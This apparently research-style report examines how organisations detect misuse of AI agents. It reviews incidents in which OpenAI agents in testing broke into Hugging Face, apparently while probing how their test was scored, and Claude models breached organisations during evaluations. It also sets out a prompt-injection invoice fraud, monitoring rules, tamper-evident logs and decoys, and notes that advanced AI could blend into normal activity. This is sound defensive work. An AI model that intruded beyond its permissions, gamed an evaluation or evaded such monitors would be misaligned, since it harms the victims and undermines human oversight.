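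Salesloft wrote on 20 August that it had "detected" the problem, without explaining how. The notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer who read it that day could have followed the instructions without learning of any reason to check for missing data. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft later notified the affected organisations. Larsen and colleagues don't report whether any customer's own alerts had fired before those notifications.

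The theft left evidence. The intruder deleted records of the queries, but the underlying logs survived. Google published 20 network addresses connected with the attack, and 18 of them were exit points of Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. A sales chatbot has little reason to connect through Tor. The manipulated accounts agent would leave no such clue, because it would be running on its usual machine. No source establishes that hundreds of companies missed the theft, but if they did, misuse by the agent itself would probably have been even harder to notice.

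### Intrusions by agents in testing

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July.

CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) quotes Kurtz's explanation of why the activity went undetected at first. He said Hugging Face's security tools picked it up and generated plenty of information but "failed to raise enough alarms that the administrators were paged". By his account, staff saw some of it but lost time because they could not piece it together.

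If Kurtz is right, this failure differed from the one in the accounts example because the signals existed but were hard to connect. Canale tried to solve that problem in simulation with graph fusion. But Kurtz was describing another company's systems while launching a CrowdStrike product that uses AI to help defenders, so Hugging Face's own account would be better evidence.

Kurtz also argued that the agents' limited goal, not the defence, spared Hugging Face from worse harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly supports him on the goal. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. This finding doesn't establish how much the company's response achieved.

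Two other cases took longer to become known. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the government received a report in September. These dates don't show whether the portal's own monitoring had flagged anything before then. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

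### The cases side by side

"Not reported" in the table means that the accounts described above leave the question open.

| Type | Case | Identity used | Access permitted? | Did an alert fire? | Who noticed? | From what signal? | After how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Security policy changed | Not reported | Yes, by most accounts | Not reported | The company | An accident | Not reported |
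| Misuse | Code fix among 100 agents | Not reported | Apparently | Not reported | The team | Not reported | Afterwards, with no time given |
| Misuse, staged | Red Canary's invoice email | The agent's, on behalf of a user | Yes | Not reported. Sign-in risk was "none" | Nobody, as this was a test | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Misuse | Meta forum advice | Not reported for the agent. An employee acted on the advice | Apparently | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Exposure lasted nearly two hours |
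| Misuse, in a test | AISI's 19 actions | Not reported | Technically possible, but unsanctioned | Not reported | AISI | Not reported | Not reported |
| Theft | Salesloft Drift | Drift's tokens | The tokens were valid, but the holder had no right to them | Not reported | Salesloft said it detected the problem | Not reported | 12 days from first known use to revocation |
| Intrusion | Medicare portal | Not reported | No | Not reported | OpenAI knew by August | Not reported | About two months |
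| Intrusion | Hugging Face | Stolen and forged credentials, according to Kurtz | No | Too few alarms to page anyone, according to Kurtz | Hugging Face | Not reported | Disclosed within five days of the start |
| Intrusion | Anthropic's evaluations | Not reported | No | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Disclosed more than three months after the earliest |

None of these accounts describes an alert leading to the discovery of misuse, but they do not confirm that no alerts fired either. The changed security policy is the closest to a confirmed case of misuse without an alert, but it rests on one vendor's story about an unnamed customer.

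### Tracing an agent from one organisation to another

OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion to find that its own agents were probably responsible. It was in an unusually good position to find out, since it had built the agents and was running the evaluation. METR counted about 1,200 agents in that evaluation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face would have had no access to any of this information, and even OpenAI would not have known at first that there was an attack to explain.

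Stolen credentials make tracing even harder, because Hugging Face's logs would presumably have recorded much of the activity as coming from the credentials' owners. The victim may have only a network address that belongs to a large cloud provider and could have been used by any of its customers.

No agent acted by itself in the Salesloft theft, but the records were still divided between companies. Salesloft had held the tokens, Salesforce had processed the queries, and the customers owned the data. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to open a support case with Salesforce to find out which queries the thief had run. Before doing so, a customer might know that someone had used Drift's access but not what data they had taken.

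The same difficulty arises within one company when agents pass work to each other. In Kurtz's second story, an investigator would have to trace Agent 12's change back to the first agent's message, and then to whoever set up the group. VentureBeat compared products from four large vendors at the conference and found that none tracked handoffs between agents.

Invoice fraud can be discovered more simply, though slowly. When the accounts agent sends $9,400 to the thief, the real supplier doesn't get paid. The supplier may send a reminder a month later, and someone in Dana's department would then compare the bank details with the supplier's. Someone at the supplier would notice first, because the payment was missing, which no security log records. If an agent copied customer data, nobody would be waiting for money, so the copying might never be discovered this way.

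### Which incidents become public

Published incidents are a poor measure of how well alerts work, because a company that catches misuse early has little reason to publicise it. Suppose 100 companies each suffer one case of agent misuse. Alerts catch 60, employees find another five by chance, and nobody ever notices the remaining 35. If only two of the 60 become public, along with four of the five, readers may conclude that alerts usually fail, because four of the six incidents they see were found by chance. In this example, alerts caught 60 of the 65 cases that anyone noticed.

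Now suppose alerts catch only ten, employees again find five by chance, and 85 stay hidden. If two of the ten and four of the five become public, readers see the same six incidents. They therefore cannot tell from the public record whether alerts catch 60% of misuse or 10%.

The published delays have a similar bias. They are probably shorter than the true delays, because incidents that people find quickly are reported first. If an agent misuses a permission in September 2026 and nobody notices until the following March, nothing published before then can include the case. This matters particularly for AI agents, since many companies have only recently begun to use them.

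Incidents that cross from one organisation to another are also more likely to become public. Salesloft had customers to notify, and OpenAI's agents broke into a company that could publish its own account. We know the dates in these cases because several parties had to work out what happened. When an agent misuses a permission inside its own company, there may be no outsider to complain, and the company can fix the mistake without telling anyone. The Meta incident stayed inside one company, and the public learned of it through a news report.

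Security vendors often know about private incidents, but they choose which to describe. Kurtz, for example, told his stories around the time CrowdStrike launched related products. ITPro's *'The threat landscape is moving so quickly'* reports that the company sees AI security as "the largest market opportunity in our history". Vendors have little reason to publicise cases in which a customer's existing tools caught an agent's mistake quickly.

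Hardly any of the accounts explain what monitoring was in place, so even confirmation that alerts did not expose the misuse would be hard to interpret. The company whose policy changed may have had no alert rule for policy edits, or one that excluded the chief executive's account. It may never have sent the relevant log to its SIEM, or an analyst may have closed a correct alert as a false positive. Only some of these explanations would mean that the misuse was hard to detect. The others are ordinary gaps in monitoring that would also have hidden the same change if a person had made it.

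## What organisations report about the agents in their systems

Surveys can include companies that have had no incident to disclose, or never noticed one. They can't measure misuse that nobody found, but they can cover conditions that would help to hide it, such as agents missing from any inventory, shared or borrowed credentials, agents with no named owner, permissions wider than the task requires, and logs that never reach the SOC.

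Four surveys give enough detail about their respondents to be worth comparing. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, ran two of them in January 2026. The identity company Aembit paid for one, which Baron (2026) presents in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. Token Security, another identity company, paid for the other, which is reported in *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Both sponsors helped write the questions, and CSA's analysts interpreted the answers. Deloitte (2026) surveyed senior leaders for its annual report on AI in business. The SANS Institute surveyed security staff and executives about AI, and Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises so do the risks* gives the size of each group.

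| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals | Aembit | How an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts | 43% use a shared or generic service account, and 31% a person's identity |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | Discovery of previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% had found some |
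| Deloitte | 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries | Deloitte, which sells consulting | Governance of autonomous agents | 21% have a "mature model" |
| SANS Institute | 536 practitioners and 57 executives | Sponsors include Backslash Security | Whether the organisation has a formal AI risk programme | 50% of leaders and 36% of practitioners said yes |

CSA collected the answers from Baron's 228 respondents online and doesn't describe any random selection. People who worry about agents may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them, and a larger sample would not correct for that. Even with random selection, the 43% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

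### Agents missing from the inventory

In survey results announced by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of respondents said they had found previously unknown AI agents during the past year, and 41% had made such a discovery more than once. The Alliance's headline was that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", but an agent is no longer unknown once a company has found it. The results show that inventories were often incomplete, but they don't show how many companies still have agents they haven't found.

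In the same survey, 68% of respondents expressed high confidence in their view of their agents. The two shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have been highly confident and also found agents they didn't know about. Their confidence could be complacent, or it could be reasonable, since a company that has just searched its systems and removed stray agents has better grounds for confidence than before.

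Other surveys use different standards for knowing where agents are. Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), which covers a CSA survey of more than 285 professionals, reports that 21% had a real-time inventory of active agents. A company with a good list that it updates weekly would presumably fall outside that 21%. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access and what they were authorised to do. Strata and Okta both sell identity products.

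One AI leader interviewed by Deloitte discovered that their company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running, because its teams had developed them without central tracking.

Only 21% of respondents in the Token survey had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. If Dana's company replaced its accounts agent but left the old account active, that account could still edit supplier records. Because the old account should be idle, a simple alert on any activity would work well, but only if somebody remembered that the account existed.

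### Shared and borrowed credentials

Baron's question about identity is the closest measure of the four arrangements described earlier. Besides the 43% with shared accounts and the 31% with agents under a person's identity, 52% used an application or workload identity, 36% gave the agent a dedicated identity, and 12% were unsure. Respondents could choose several answers, so the share of companies with at least one of the two riskier arrangements, shared accounts and agents under a person's identity, is between 43% and 74%.

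Baron concludes in a heading that most agents borrow an identity. The survey can't establish this because it counted organisations, not agents. A company with 300 agents has the same weight as a company with two, and neither had to say how many of its agents used each arrangement.

Baron also reports that only 32% of respondents could distinguish "very clearly" between the actions of agents and people. The remaining 68% therefore includes anyone who could do so fairly clearly, but Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent* (2026), a press release for the same survey, omits the word "very".

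69% of Baron's respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, though only 25% agreed strongly. By contrast, 84% of respondents to the Strata survey doubted that they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). An audit requires proof, which may explain some of the difference. Without a test on real log entries, it is hard to know which group judged its own records more accurately.

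### Owners and excess permissions

Most companies can name a team that decides how agents authenticate and what they can access, though which team varies between companies. Baron found that 28% named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% an identity team, while 9% had no clear owner. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covered this survey under a headline claiming that at most companies "nobody knows", which these results do not support.

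The 9% could still understate the problem for an investigator, who needs a person to phone about a suspicious log entry. A company might answer "security" without having recorded Dana's name beside the accounts agent. Many companies may have no rule requiring them to record a name. In another survey, which Oasis Security paid for, 78% of organisations lacked policies for creating AI identities, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026).

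Excess permissions appear to be more common than missing owners, but the evidence is mostly opinion. Of Baron's respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). They did not have to compare an agent's permissions with the ones it used. A separate question about practice gives firmer support. Just over half said agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for a person or another system, and 19% were unsure. Only 18% said an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions.

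### What an access review found at a finance company

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe how one set of excess permissions arose. They deployed agents to check the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. One agent coordinated four others, whose jobs included verifying documents and retrieving credit records.

The company's IAM system could not limit a credential to a single agent's task, so the agents used production service accounts with far more access than any one case required. During access reviews, which check whether each account's permissions are justified, the company later found permissions that no role could explain. The company had designed its roles for human employees with defined duties, and the agents had no equivalent of a job description for reviewers to check their permissions against.

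The reviewers found that the agents could do more than a case required, though they found no abuse. In a regulated business, such excess access is itself a control failure. The result is encouraging in one respect, because an ordinary review exposed the problem without any specialised agent security product. In the Token survey, 68% of organisations said they conduct permission reviews, though a review that skips service accounts would have missed these permissions.

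One deployment can show that a problem exists and how it arose, but not how common it is. Guda and colleagues don't count the unjustified permissions or describe how extensive they were, and outsiders can't check the account because the audit records are confidential. The case does suggest that regulation doesn't stop companies from granting such permissions, since this company had formal audits and a legal duty to explain its decisions. Guda and colleagues' experience doesn't support their broader claim that current IAM systems in general have no process for fitting credentials to an agent's task, and some products, such as Microsoft's, now have identities designed for agents.

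### Logs that never reach the SOC

Survey evidence is thinnest on whether analysts receive agents' logs at all, and the closest figures are on how often companies monitor. In the Token survey, 59% described their monitoring as largely periodic. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) reports that only 16% of respondents monitor continuously. A quarterly check might find an agent with too much access, but in the accounts example it would come weeks after the money was stolen.

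Companies can also lose coverage they once had. Help Net Security's *A hollowed out data layer is making CISOs fly blind* describes teams that stop collecting a log source to save money without knowing which detection rules depend on it. Those rules stay in the SIEM and look active, but they no longer receive the events they need. The article gives no figure for how often this happens with agents' logs. Paul Reid of AttackIQ told IT Brew that many organisations lack the records and tools to monitor how data moves through their systems, but he gave no figure either.

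Logs that do arrive may be hard to connect. In a survey of security operations that the SANS Institute (2026) published in June, 24% of leaders called the lack of enterprise-wide visibility their biggest barrier, and practitioners complained of too many alerts that didn't connect. The survey covered security operations in general, so agents may account for little of these problems.

The finance company's agents used tools that logged each call well enough for debugging, but the entries didn't include the applicant's case number. An auditor who started from a rejected application could not reliably find the documents and checks behind the decision. The developers eventually required every call to include the case number, which meant changing and retesting every tool.

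In another failure there, agents with valid credentials and the necessary permissions applied an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying the old policy because a person had not yet approved the new one for their use. Internal audit found the mistake, which neither the agents nor the system's monitoring had flagged. The case is a weak comparison with fraud, since the cause was a slow approval and the harm was modest. It is still one of the few first-hand accounts of who noticed when an agent did the wrong thing with valid access.

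### Misuse that respondents have not found

A company that searches for unlisted agents may look worse in a survey than one that doesn't. Suppose two companies each have 20 unlisted agents. The first scans its laptops and cloud accounts, finds 15, and reports that it has discovered unknown agents. The second never looks and truthfully reports that it has discovered none. The first company is now safer because it has only five unlisted agents left, while the second still has 20, but the first company's answer increases the number of companies that report discovering unknown agents.

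Incident reports have the same difficulty, and differing definitions make it worse. In the Token survey, 65% of respondents had at least one agent-related incident in a year. Dataconomy reports a survey of security chiefs in which only 33% had an AI-related incident or near miss, although that category sounds broader than agent-related incidents. The survey also found that 47% had seen agents behave in unintended or unauthorised ways. None of these figures separates misuse from theft or intrusion.

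Every incident reported in the Token survey had a material business impact, which is odd because harmless mistakes by agents must be common. Respondents probably counted only incidents that caused visible damage. If so, the survey would also leave out misuse that caused no obvious trouble, such as reading files that the task didn't require.

### Who decides that governance is mature

Deloitte's 21% figure depends on what each leader understood by a "mature model". One leader might have been thinking of a written policy, and another of a system that blocks unauthorised actions. Deloitte prints the exact question under many of its charts, but not beside this figure, and nobody inspected the companies' controls.

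Most of the companies Deloitte surveyed made little or no use of agents, so the other 79% do not necessarily have agents running out of control. When asked, "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?", only 23% answered "moderate" or more. A company with no agents has little reason to build a mature system for governing them. The survey dates from August and September 2025, so it is a poor guide to companies that have adopted agents since.

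Deloitte surveyed only senior people, who may be more optimistic than their staff. In the SANS survey, leaders and practitioners answered the same question about a formal AI risk programme, and their answers differed by 14 percentage points. Even if both groups were random samples, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points, because the sample included only 57 executives. Heimdal, a security company, found a similar pattern when it surveyed 1,000 IT professionals. In the US, 29% of top executives thought their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who managed it. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%.

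Practitioners may be wrong, because a company may have a programme that its engineers have never heard of. Such a programme is unlikely to affect how they set up an agent's account, though.

Commercial interests probably affect the choice of survey questions more than the answers people give. Aembit and Token, which sell identity products, helped write questionnaires about identity problems. A company that sells monitoring might have asked how often an existing alert caught an agent's mistake, a more useful question for this report.

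Sellers also choose which claims to support with the answers. Kolhe (2026), who leads product strategy for Okta's agent business, cites Deloitte's 21% in *Identity and Authorization* while arguing that every agent security problem is one of identity and authorisation. The doctored invoice is a counterexample to at least the identity half of that claim, because the accounts agent's identity was correct throughout.

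## Monitoring that could catch misuse

The invoice fraud left evidence in three places. The mail server kept the doctored PDF, the software that runs the accounts agent handled every call the agent made, and the finance system logged the change to supplier 4471. A detection rule can compare these only if they are marked as parts of the same job, so a company has to add that marking to its records before it writes rules to catch this kind of misuse.

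### One identifier for the whole task

When Dana asks the agent to pay the morning's invoices, the software that runs it can create an identifier for each invoice. It can then attach that identifier to the documents the agent reads, each tool call and its parameters, the credential behind the call, and the resulting change. The linked record of the fraud might look like this:

```
task      T-20418   type=pay_invoice   parent=R-611
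request   09:10:00  dana.reed  "Pay the invoices that came in this morning"
agent     accounts-agent   owner=dana.reed
purpose   pay suppliers what the company owes them

step 1    09:13:40  read_attachment    file=invoice_4471.pdf  from=outside email  copy=D-8813
step 2    09:14:00  edit_bank_details  supplier=4471  old=...3310  new=...8826
                    token=51  result=changed
step 3    09:14:20  pay_supplier       supplier=4471  amount=9400  account=...8826
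                    token=52  result=paid
```

The `copy` field points to the text of the attachment as the agent received it. An analyst who opened the PDF would probably miss the hidden sentence, but would find it in the stored text.

This record shows which task the change belonged to and what the agent had read 20 seconds earlier, but it doesn't prove that the invoice caused the change. Giving each invoice its own identifier narrows the search. If forty invoices shared one, an analyst would have to check all forty for a hidden instruction.

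Software for debugging agents already records much of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for tracing software, sets common names for the fields that describe a model call. The conventions are still in "Development" status, so the names may change. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, publishes sample code that puts the conversation's identifier, the agent's name and the tool call's arguments into one record.

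Debugging records often don't show whose authority an agent acted on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history can show an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient. For work that passes between agents, Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log event with one identifier for the whole workflow and another for the previous step. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) proposes a single chain from the user's request to the final action, and predicts that without a standard, the first cross-industry requirement for such a chain will probably follow an incident.

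*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that covers most of the chain. Each entry has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effect, the sources the agent had read, the agent's software versions, and any agent that delegated the work.

In one test, researchers planted a prompt injection in synthetic logs and searched for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct. A lookup on the structured fields returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote the failures and the queries themselves, and compared the prototype with plain logs, not a mature audit product. The test also began after the harm, so it is better evidence that linked records help investigators than that they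 help raise alerts.

### An owner and a purpose for each agent

A register of agents supplies the owner and purpose in the linked record. Microsoft's report on risky agents lists each agent's sponsors, so at least one product already shows those names with alerts.

A rule needs a purpose more specific than "pays invoices". Dana could write that the agent pays suppliers against approved orders, changes bank details only after somebody has confirmed them by phone, and never sends files outside the company. A monitor can check each of these conditions in the linked record. The agent should not be able to edit the entry, because a manipulated agent could then change the conditions it is checked against.

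### Storage the agent cannot alter

An agent that can edit its own log can erase evidence of misuse, so something else should write the log. The gateway that intercepts the agent's calls is a good choice if the agent's account has no access to where the log is stored. Oswal and Cadeddu object to controls that run inside the agent's own process because a failure there can disable both the agent and its controls.

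The company can also make later changes visible with a hash chain. A hash function turns any entry into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the entry produces a different one. Each new fingerprint also covers the one before:

```
fingerprint(n) = hash( entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1) )
```

If somebody later changed the new account number in step 2, its fingerprint would no longer match the one that went into step 3.

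Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry followed it. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 exposed those changes too. Neither method exposed a complete, internally consistent false log, which the researchers detected only by comparing it with fingerprints they had already published on a blockchain. A company guarding against its own agent has little need to publish fingerprints this way, and the researchers consider a chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

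The full prototype needed about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. A company whose agents perform 200,000 actions a day would need about 100 megabytes of storage a day, although storing prompts and invoices would add far more. Checking one entry doesn't require the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for an entry in a log of 80 million events took up only three kilobytes.

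Ordinary cloud logs already have some protection against undetected tampering. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, signs digests of its log files. In *NovaFabric*, however, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) read the documentation of eleven products for tracing agents and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident. NovaFabric is a competing design, but anyone can check the claim against the same documents.

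A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete or false. If an agent bypasses the gateway, its actions are not logged. In NovaFabric's tests, the system recorded every expected model call and MCP call, but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios specified. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record.

The checks themselves can fail unnoticed. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A company should occasionally alter a test entry and see whether anybody receives an alert.

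### Six detection rules

With linked records in place, a monitor could apply six rules to the accounts agent.

| Rule | Fires when | Misuse it would catch | Likely false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own permissions | An agent edits a policy, role or limit that applies to itself | An agent raising its own payment limit | Agents whose job is to manage access |
| First use | An agent uses a resource, recipient or account number for the first time | Payments to a thief, files sent to a stranger | New suppliers, newly installed systems |
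| Sensitive change | A payment or outside message follows a sensitive change, with no confirmation on record | The invoice fraud | Confirmations that staff forgot to record |
| No request | Somebody's identity is active without a login session or task request from that person | An agent using a borrowed login at night, some stolen tokens | Scheduled jobs, requests made by phone |
| Volume | A task reads or sends far more data than others of its type | Copying a customer database | Audits, data migrations |
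| Decoy | An agent touches a record, credential or tool that no task needs | Snooping and bulk copying | Backups, search indexing, agents that explore |

The own-permissions rule should produce few alerts because most agents have no reason to edit access policies. It would have caught the policy change in Kurtz's story about the Fortune 50 company, provided the monitor had a record of which policies applied to which agents. The rule also needs to follow the task identifier across accounts, or an agent could evade it by asking a second agent to make the edit.

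The own-permissions rule is a signature, meaning a rule written to detect a known danger. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts about detecting AI systems outside human control, reports that signatures have historically worked better in cyber security than generic anomaly detection. However, one interviewee considered anomaly detection the best approach to previously unseen threats.

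Microsoft sells a version of the first-use rule. Its protection for agent identities flags an agent that accesses resources outside its normal pattern, as well as sudden jumps in sign-ins and failed access attempts. But the accounts agent uses the finance system every day, so the fraud probably wouldn't trigger Microsoft's rule. Catching it requires checking the account number inside the call.

The sensitive-change rule checks for a missing step, not just for a payment after a change of bank details, because honest changes also lead to payments. If the supplier really has changed banks, the record will contain Dana's confirmation before the payment. Waiting a week doesn't help a thief, because the confirmation will still be missing. The confirmation has to come from Dana's own login, or the manipulated agent could write it.

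*TraceAegis* offers some support for checking the order of steps. It learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls from gateway logs and flags departures from it. During a red-team exercise at a technology company, the researchers moved a verification step after the step it should have preceded, and they report that the system detected this and another planted change.

Alerts based on learned sequences can also overwhelm analysts. In Canale's simulation, adding a general sequence model's signals to graph fusion produced 1,425 false positives a day, so Canale left the model out of the recommended system. A rule written only for bank details should produce far fewer alerts.

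The proposed no-request rule would check every action under Dana's name for either her own login session or a task she had requested. It couldn't distinguish Dana from an agent on her laptop while she was logged in. Microsoft documents a narrower check that flags an agent when a user Microsoft already considers risky takes part in a delegated sign-in.

Canale's hourly baselines for each database table, described earlier, are the best evidence for the volume rule. Task identifiers would allow a tighter comparison. Paying one invoice should require one supplier's record, so a task that reads 3,000 is suspicious even during the hour when the nightly backup reads every record. An agent that copied one extra record per task would still escape detection.

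### Decoys

Decoys work without a model of normal activity. Manivannan and Alharthi explain in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) that any contact with a decoy is suspicious because no legitimate workflow has a reason to reach it. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists the four classic kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Dana's company could add a fictitious supplier that has never sent an invoice. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) extends the idea to fake tools, which an open-source detector can add to an agent's list of available tools.

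In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on AI agents attacking a mock records service. In the first runs, a debugging page leaked a real key, while the decoys, including a fake backup file, were elsewhere. In both runs with decoys, the agent found the real key and exported the records in six calls without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then put the bait where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with a small language model, 20 for each setup.

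| Debugging page | Sessions with records exported, of 20 | Sessions with access revoked, of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 | 19 |

Removing the leak was enough to stop the exports. The fake key's contribution was to reveal and cut off the attacker.

Where a decoy is placed matters just as much for the accounts agent. A fictitious supplier record would expose an agent that copied the whole supplier table, since the copy would include it. It would not expose the invoice fraud, because the agent had no reason to open the record.

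AI agents also undermine the assumption that honest users leave decoys alone. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found a fake key, used that instead and lost its access. In a later test, a legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it. Using a decoy is therefore strong evidence of a problem with an agent, but not proof.

Hostile agents may learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one attack agent identified open-source honeypots (entire fake systems) in 97% of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, and in 19% without them. A single fake supplier among thousands may be harder to recognise, but these results don't cover that case.

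### The rules applied to the invoice fraud

The table compares the fraud with an honest change on another day, when Dana confirms a supplier's new account by phone and then asks the agent to update it.

| Rule | The thief's change | The change Dana confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Own permissions | No alert | No alert |
| First use | Fires at 09:14:00, before the payment | Fires when the agent enters the new account |
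| Sensitive change | Fires at 09:14:20, when the agent requests the payment | No alert |
| No request | No alert, because Dana had asked the agent to pay invoices | No alert |
| Volume | No alert | No alert |
| Decoy | No alert | No alert |

Four of the six rules miss the fraud, and the first-use rule treats both changes alike. Only the rule that checks for a confirmation distinguishes them. The gateway can stop the payment if it applies this rule before forwarding the agent's request. If the SIEM applies the rule to the finance system's log instead, the alert comes after the $9,400 has been paid.

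The first-use rule fires 20 seconds before the payment, which is too little time for an analyst but plenty for a program.

The rule that separates the two cases would not stop a thief who phoned Dana, posed as the supplier and persuaded her to confirm the account. The same trick works on companies with human clerks.

### Baselines for each agent and type of task

A baseline can help separate the two changes if it accounts for what the agent was supposed to be doing. Suppose that over six months the accounts agent completed 5,000 invoice payments and 26 supplier updates. It changed bank details three times, always as part of a supplier update.

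| Baseline | Tasks | Bank changes | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole agent | 5,026 | 3 | 0.06% |
| Supplier updates only | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Invoice payments only | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

The honest change and the thief's both look rare when compared with the agent's whole history. When compared only with past tasks of the same type, the honest change looks fairly ordinary among supplier updates, while the thief's is the first of its kind in 5,000 invoice payments. The task type has to come from Dana's request rather than from the agent, because a manipulated agent could relabel its work as a supplier update.

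Microsoft already learns a baseline for each agent, but its documentation doesn't describe separate baselines for different tasks. New agents have no history from which to learn either kind. A company could compare them with agents that do similar work, as some products compare employees with their teams. Canale did not implement these peer-group baselines, so the simulation doesn't measure how well they work.

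Even a good baseline won't catch all misuse. An interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. An agent that knew how the company monitored it might wait for a genuine supplier update before changing the account number.

### Combining signals within an alert budget

Sending every first use to an analyst would soon exhaust the alert budget. The fusion method from Canale's experiments can combine these weak signals, and the task identifier determines which ones belong together. In the formula given earlier, for example, a new account number might have a weight of 0.5, a bank change during an invoice payment 0.5, and a missing confirmation 0.6.

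| Event | Risk after the thief's event | Risk after the honest event |
|---|---:|---:|
| New account number | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bank change during an invoice payment | 0.75 | Does not apply |
| Payment without confirmation | 0.90 | Does not apply |

If the alert threshold is 0.7, the thief's task crosses it at 09:14:00, before the agent requests the payment. The honest task never does.

These weights are invented. A company would have to choose its own by running the rules on past work and raising the threshold until false alerts fell within its limit. The formula also treats signals as independent, although the first two here describe the same edit, so the true risk at that point may be closer to 0.5 than to 0.75. A careful design would count overlapping signals only once.

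Some alerts should bypass the score. Agents rarely edit their own permissions or use a fake key, so an analyst can review every case. For noisy detectors, Canale suggests setting a separate budget or requiring another detector to support their signals.

### Responding before the payment

The mildest response is to hold the payment while the agent continues with other invoices. If the alert is false, an honest supplier gets paid a few hours late, so the company can hold payments on fairly weak evidence. Meanwhile, an analyst calls Dana, who phones the supplier on a number that was on file before the change.

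The company shouldn't call the employee about every signal. Canale and Soulis observe that a false positive normally takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but an automatic notice interrupts an employee who did nothing wrong. They expect a detector that does this constantly to lose its users' trust within a day.

Revoking the agent's token is more drastic because it stops all the agent's work. Revocation also has to take effect quickly. In the earlier example, the token for editing supplier records stayed valid until 09:20, six minutes after the fraud. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch on every request, so revocation applies to the agent's next action even if its credential hasn't expired.

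Ghifiardi measured an automatic version on Google's cloud. When a client with a valid token logged in to a decoy, the decoy raised an alert and the gateway revoked the client's access. The gateway refused the client's next export within 303 milliseconds after the login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement without realistic background traffic, but the response was about 66 times faster than needed to match the thief's 20 seconds. Ghifiardi's revocations expired after 15 minutes, which is sensible when a legitimate agent might have logged in to the decoy.

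Commercial products may be slower. Microsoft can block agents that its system flags as risky, but all its risk detections for agents run offline, after the activity. A block might therefore come too late to stop the fraud that triggered it, though it could prevent later fraud.

Someone then has to work out what happened, and Manivannan and Alharthi used an AI agent to do this after contact with a decoy in Amazon's cloud. The agent wrote a report within four to five minutes and, by the researchers' own scoring, fully reconstructed nine of ten test scenarios.

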